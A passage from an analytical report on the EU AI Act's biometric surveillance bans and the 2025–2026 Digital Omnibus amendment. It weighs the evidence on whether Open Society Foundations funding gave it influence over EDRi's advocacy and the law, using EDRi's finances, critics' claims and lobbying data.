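If the police instead search the station's recordings the next day, the search is retrospective and falls under the high-risk rules rather than the ban. Those rules do not apply until December 2027, but until then police still have to follow data protection law and their own national rules. Police cannot avoid the ban by waiting a few seconds, because the Act counts identification with "limited short delays" as live (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

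### The bans in practice

The Commission published guidelines on interpreting the original bans in February 2025, two days after the bans began to apply. The guidelines are not binding, but regulators use them. For example, *Prohibited practices*, an overview of the bans by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, is based on them. The guidelines cannot remove the police exceptions, which are part of the law.

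For their first 18 months as law, the bans had no working enforcement system. According to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the rules for enforcing them would apply only from 2 August 2026, and in May of that year governments were still choosing the responsible authorities.

That report was the first annual review of whether the list of bans should change. Most of the member states at a consultation meeting in May 2025 saw no need to change the list, and nine sent written statements agreeing. They had too little experience of the bans to judge them. This left little prospect of closing the gaps EDRi still complained about, such as the lack of a ban on emotion recognition by police and border authorities.

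### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the Act through the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to several EU digital laws. The proposal would delay the high-risk rules until standards and other guidance were ready, with a final deadline of 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as biometrics. The delay would cover, for example, software that analyses CVs, school exams and loan applications, according to Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025).

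The Commission also proposed to drop a registration duty. Under the original Act, a company that decides its system is not high-risk, even though it is used in a high-risk area such as policing or employment, must enter that decision in a public database. Without these entries, regulators might not know which companies had exempted themselves.

EDRi opposed the whole amendment. More than 133 organisations and experts had already urged the Commission not to reopen the Act. EDRi and 39 other groups then signed an open letter that Amnesty International published before the 2026 trilogue. After negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, EDRi called on Parliament and the Council in *AI Omnibus deal* (2026) to reject it.

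Supporters of the delay argued that companies could not comply with rules whose standards and guidance were unfinished. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) said the amendment would bring greater legal certainty. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), written with eight partner organisations, replied that the Commission should have finished the guidance and given regulators enough money and staff. It also warned that the delay rewards companies for selling early. Systems on the market before the new date may escape most of the high-risk rules unless someone substantially modifies them, and those used by public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

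Parliament voted against EDRi's position by a wide margin. The Council gave the amendment final approval on 29 June 2026, and it is now in force.

The campaigners got some of what they wanted on the details. Companies must still register systems they have exempted from the high-risk rules, but they no longer have to publish their reasons or the countries where they sell the system. Fundamental rights impact assessments are also still required. Organisations may now reuse parts of their data protection assessments for them, and EDRi fears that some will use this to skip the wider questions. Equality bodies and other rights watchdogs will have to rely more on market regulators for access to companies' documents.

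The amendment's new ban on AI-generated sexual abuse material takes effect in December 2026. EDRi agreed that the harms were severe but objected to the wording, which it thought could cover lawful adult content and general-purpose systems that other people misuse. It also objected to the procedure, because the negotiators had bypassed the Act's annual review for adding bans while leaving emotion recognition at borders legal.

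EDRi called the result a rollback of the Act, but Fazlioglu (2026) wrote in *Rewriting the rules of AI* that the Act's overall structure and risk-based approach remained intact. For biometric surveillance, the main change is that the high-risk rules for retrospective identification will take effect 16 months later than planned. EDRi's analysis lists no change to the police exceptions for live identification.

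## Whether the grants bought influence

OSF's grants could have bought influence over the AI Act only if they changed what EDRi asked for or how much it could do, and EDRi then changed the law. No public evidence shows that OSF set EDRi's demands. EDRi, along with many other groups, probably affected Parliament's position, but the size of its effect is unknown.

### The critics' case

*SOROSAID* (2025), by the Center for Fundamental Rights, makes the most direct accusation. It calls OSF's funding "a transaction for political gain" and a case of political corruption. The Center, a conservative think tank in Budapest that supported Viktor Orbán's government, counted the meetings that twenty of OSF's most heavily funded European grantees held with members of the European Parliament between 2020 and 2023. EDRi held 140 of the 1,587 meetings, the fourth-highest number.

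The count shows that EDRi had regular access to lawmakers, but not what they discussed. It covers meetings on every subject from October 2020, when Parliament's data begin. In those years EDRi was also lobbying on online platforms, Europol's powers and the scanning of private messages for child abuse material. The Center never mentions the AI Act, and it cites no grant agreement, message or change in EDRi's position that would connect a meeting to OSF's wishes. It argues that one can "reasonably assume" Soros's money played a role whenever Parliament condemns Hungary or promotes causes the Center opposes. It also describes the most active lobbyists as "primarily on the Open Society payroll", which is wrong for EDRi, since OSF bodies never supplied more than about a fifth of its income.

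The Patriots for Europe Foundation belongs to a European alliance of nationalist parties that includes Orbán's Fidesz. It published *Influence of NGOs on the European legislative process*, a study by the consultant Thibault Kerlirzin. The study focuses on OSF, the Gates Foundation and the World Economic Forum, and neither its summary nor its recommendations mention EDRi. Its data on lobby groups come from the first half of 2021, around the time the Commission proposed the AI Act, so they don't cover what happened later in Parliament and the Council.

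Kerlirzin looked for influence by comparing what NGOs recommended with what the Commission adopted. This comparison can't show whether a group persuaded the Commission or already agreed with it. He also proposes that the EU publish minutes of lobby meetings and that NGOs declare funding from non-EU organisations on their homepages, which would make influence easier to assess. EDRi already names its foundation donors on its website.

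Patriots for Europe Foundation's *NGOs and Lobbying* (2025) reports that the European Parliament has approved a new body to examine NGOs that receive EU support. Its work would reveal little about OSF and EDRi, because the only EU institution among EDRi's listed donors in 2025 was the European Data Protection Supervisor, which gave €14,000.

Brussels Signal, a right-leaning news site, covered OSF's European grants after the American researcher Jennica Pounds turned OSF's public database into a spreadsheet in May 2025. The article puts the European total at $701 million and names several large recipients, such as the European Council on Foreign Relations, but not EDRi. It repeats critics' claims that the grants are meant to influence political agendas. Pounds said she wasn't close enough to European politics to know what the large grants to Roma organisations were achieving.

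### Who set EDRi's demands

EDRi's members control its policies, and nine organisations drafted the coalition's 2021 demands on the AI Act. OSF had no vote in EDRi, so it could not have added a demand on its own. But some voting members have their own OSF grants. Bits of Freedom, one of the nine drafters, listed OSF among its funders for 2023. OSF's policy office also signed the 2021 statement, which could mean that OSF helped shape it or just that OSF agreed with it.

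OSF's grants probably increased how much EDRi could do rather than changing what it asked for. A foundation that wants a ban on facial recognition in public can find a group that already wants one and pay for more staff, without giving it instructions. EDRi was campaigning against mass surveillance before the Commission proposed the Act, and the issue appears in its 2020 entry in the EU's lobbying register, which the website LobbyFacts reproduces.

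OSF's funding gave it some leverage over EDRi. EDRi's income in 2022 exceeded its spending by about €172,000. Without OSF's money, and with everything else unchanged, it would have had a deficit of about €216,000, an eighth of its spending. EDRi had many other funders and might have cut costs or found a replacement, but it had a good reason to keep OSF satisfied.

Between 2022 and 2025, EDRi's income grew by 32 percent while OSF's contribution fell by 45 percent. EDRi kept demanding the same bans and opposed the AI Omnibus. This is fairly good evidence that its position on AI no longer depended on OSF. It is weaker evidence that the position was independent between 2020 and 2022, when EDRi could not know that other funders would step in.

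Much of the new money came from other foundations, such as MacArthur. If they want roughly what OSF wants, EDRi could replace OSF's money without any change in its incentives. EDRi's growth therefore shows that it could manage with less from OSF, but not that it is independent of foundations as a group.

### The limits on donations

EDRi's fundraising policy requires it to check, before accepting money from anyone, that the gift would not compromise its independence. EDRi accepts project money from companies only if the project was its own idea, and a similar rule covers EU institutions but not foundations.

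In 2025, Vodafone Germany gave EDRi €250,000, or 11.6 percent of EDRi's 2024 income. This exceeded EDRi's 7.5 percent limit on a single corporate donation, which came to about €161,000 that year. Total corporate donations were 17 percent of EDRi's 2025 income, within its separate 30 percent limit.

EDRi does not appear to have changed the rule to accommodate Vodafone. Its funding page gave the same two limits in June 2021 and still does, above a donor list that includes Vodafone. But the full policy lets the board approve larger donations case by case, an exception the funding page omits, and the board may well have approved this one. The finance chapter of EDRi's 2025 report names Vodafone as a leading donor without mentioning the limit or a board decision.

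A fine against Vodafone may explain the €250,000 gift to EDRi. In June 2025 Germany's federal data protection authority fined the company €45 million, partly for security flaws that let outsiders take over customers' eSIM profiles. According to the authority's press release, BfDI (2025), Vodafone also donated several million euros to organisations that promote data protection and digital literacy, to show that it had understood the importance of data protection. The authority does not name the recipients, so the gift to EDRi may or may not have been part of that money.

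If the 7.5 percent limit had covered foundations, it would have ruled out much of OSF's funding during the AI Act negotiations. It would have capped each foundation's giving at about €103,000 in 2022. OSF bodies together gave nearly four times that amount. Ford, Mercator and Luminate each gave about twice the limit, so EDRi could hardly have applied it to them all without shrinking.

### How much advocacy OSF's money could have paid for

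EDRi spent €536,009 on advocacy in 2022, when OSF bodies supplied about 21 percent of its income. If EDRi spread the OSF money evenly across its activities, OSF paid for about €111,000 of the advocacy. On the same assumption, OSF paid for about €87,000 of the €421,870 that EDRi spent on campaigns and communications, a category more likely than advocacy to include much of Reclaim Your Face's public work.

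The €111,000 covers EDRi's advocacy on all laws, not only the AI Act. EDRi's accounts divide spending by type of work, such as advocacy or fundraising, not by law, so they don't show the AI Act's share. Calculating it would require staff time records and the terms of each grant. As an illustration, if AI took up a quarter of the advocacy, OSF's part would be about €28,000, and if it took up half, about €55,000.

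Even the grant terms might not show whether OSF paid for EDRi's work on AI. If OSF paid for a project on platforms that EDRi would have carried out anyway, EDRi could move its own unrestricted money from platforms to AI. OSF would then in effect have paid for AI work that was not in the grant terms.

### EDRi's claim about Parliament

EDRi overstated how many demands Parliament had met and credited the result to "our advocacy". Its partners were more cautious. After the committee vote, Access Now's *Big wins, but gaps remain* warned of "troubling gaps". After the full vote, Social Europe's *European Parliament on AI Act* credited the result to 80 groups rather than EDRi alone.

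The campaign made similar claims at earlier stages. Reclaim Your Face's *How can you influence the AI Act* called the mere appearance of the word "prohibit" in the Commission's draft a huge success. *Our voices have been heard* said the campaign's members had helped defeat an attempt, led by the centre-right European People's Party, to weaken Parliament's 2021 report. These claims are plausible because the politicians did what the campaigners had already been pushing for. But they might have done so anyway, and the campaign had an incentive to tell its supporters that they had made a difference.

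Filomena Chirico, a European Commission official, offered some outside support for EDRi's effectiveness. She said the network's breadth lets it supply facts and examples from across Europe, which makes its EU advocacy more effective. She was speaking generally, and EDRi chose to print the remark in its annual report, but she worked in the department responsible for digital policy and had been lobbied in this way herself.

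AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit, credited civil society with getting mandatory fundamental rights impact assessments into the December 2023 deal, according to the European AI & Society Fund's *European Civil Society on the AI Act deal*. This claim is more believable than EDRi's because it concerns one provision that the coalition had asked for in detail, but AlgorithmWatch is still a campaign group crediting its own side.

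### Other reasons Parliament supported a ban

Data protection authorities were asking for much the same thing. In June 2021, five months before the coalition published its full list of demands, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor jointly called for a general ban on using AI to recognise people in publicly accessible spaces. Lawmakers who wanted a ban could therefore cite the EU's own privacy regulators rather than rely on campaigners. The Supervisor does have a link to EDRi, since it helps pay for the group's annual conference.

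Party politics mattered too. In 2022 the Liberals joined the Social Democrats and Greens in pressing for a permanent ban, even on searches for missing people, according to Biometric Update's *European Parliament asks for proposed amendments to AI Act and gets thousands*. Parties had split in a similar way over the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. Left-wing and Green members mostly proposed amendments that strengthened privacy, while other groups mostly proposed ones that weakened it, as *David and Goliath* (2019) reports from a civil society group's data. Many of EDRi's allies on the AI Act thus came from parties that had favoured strong privacy rules for years.

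Campaigners can still help politicians who agree with them by supplying wording, evidence and a sense of public support. Twenty people from Reclaim Your Face met members of several party groups in November 2022. Biometric Update's *Newest leak of EU's AI Act doesn't satisfy naysayers on biometric surveillance* reported that Patrick Breyer, a German Pirate Party member who attended, argued that Parliament should propose a very comprehensive ban because the Council's position was so different. He was already an ally, so the meeting is better evidence of coordination than of persuasion.

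National governments then undid part of what Parliament had agreed, so if EDRi had much influence over Parliament, it had far less over the governments. France, which wanted to use AI against crime and terrorism, lobbied hard to soften the limits on biometrics, according to the Green European Journal. The Reclaim Your Face campaign itself judged the final bans to be "full of holes" in *The future of our fight against biometric mass surveillance*.

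### What researchers have found

Academic work on the AI Act gives EDRi's claim only limited support. *Language at the Heart of Lobbying Dynamics* (Loehr 2022), a master's thesis at Lund University, used software to analyse the texts from the Commission's public consultation. It found that civil society groups did better than expected, although there were fewer of them. But Loehr finished the thesis a year before Parliament adopted its position, and a close match between a group's wishes and a text doesn't prove that the group shaped the text.

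*What Survives Legalisation* (Lake, 2026), a second master's thesis, covers a longer period, comparing submissions to the 2020 consultation with the final Act. Ideas that officials could turn into enforceable duties, such as oversight and administrative responsibility, survived more visibly than broad statements of values or strategy. Lake attributes this to the way EU institutions write laws, rather than to lobbyists capturing the process. If he is right, turning its demands into detailed amendments helped the coalition. But he compared ideas and did not test whether any particular organisation changed the text.

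Palmiotto's *The AI Act Roller Coaster* (2025) traces how protection of fundamental rights rose and fell during the negotiations. It describes broad disagreement among the EU institutions about the threat AI posed to those rights and how to deal with it. This disagreement also fits the contrast between Parliament's position and the final text, since the institutions had their own views before any campaigner spoke to them.

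EDRi did not speak for all of civil society. *Between Fundamental Rights and Existential Risks* (Fenner, 2026) describes a split between traditional digital rights groups and newer, US-based groups that focus on catastrophic risks from AI, and calls the space for civil society influence in the EU "sparse". The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, an EDRi member, made a similar complaint in EDRi's *Packed with loopholes*, saying the AI Act process had suffered from a significant lack of dialogue with civil society. These accounts suggest that OSF's grantees did not control the outcome.

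### Industry's resources

The digital industry spent €97 million on EU lobbying in 2021 and €151 million in 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025). Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, took these figures from the EU's Transparency Register. EDRi spent €457,166 on advocacy in 2021 and €670,410 in 2025, so the industry spent more than 200 times as much in both years. The comparison is rough because EDRi's figures come from its accounts rather than the register, where it declared lobbying costs of €300,000 to €399,999 for 2020 and the equivalent of 5.5 full-time lobbyists.

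Companies also had more meetings. In 2023, 66 percent of the meetings that members of Parliament held on the AI Act were with corporate interests, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. The group first put the share for senior Commission officials at 86 percent and later at 78 percent. The Center for Fundamental Rights lists Corporate Europe Observatory as an OSF grantee, so readers may want to be as cautious about its interpretation as about EDRi's. Its counts are easier to check because they come from published meeting records.

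Industry's advantage on facial recognition was probably smaller than these totals suggest, because the largest technology companies concentrated on keeping general-purpose models free of new rules. EDRi's main opponents on police surveillance were national governments, which had seats in the Council and so did not need to lobby it.
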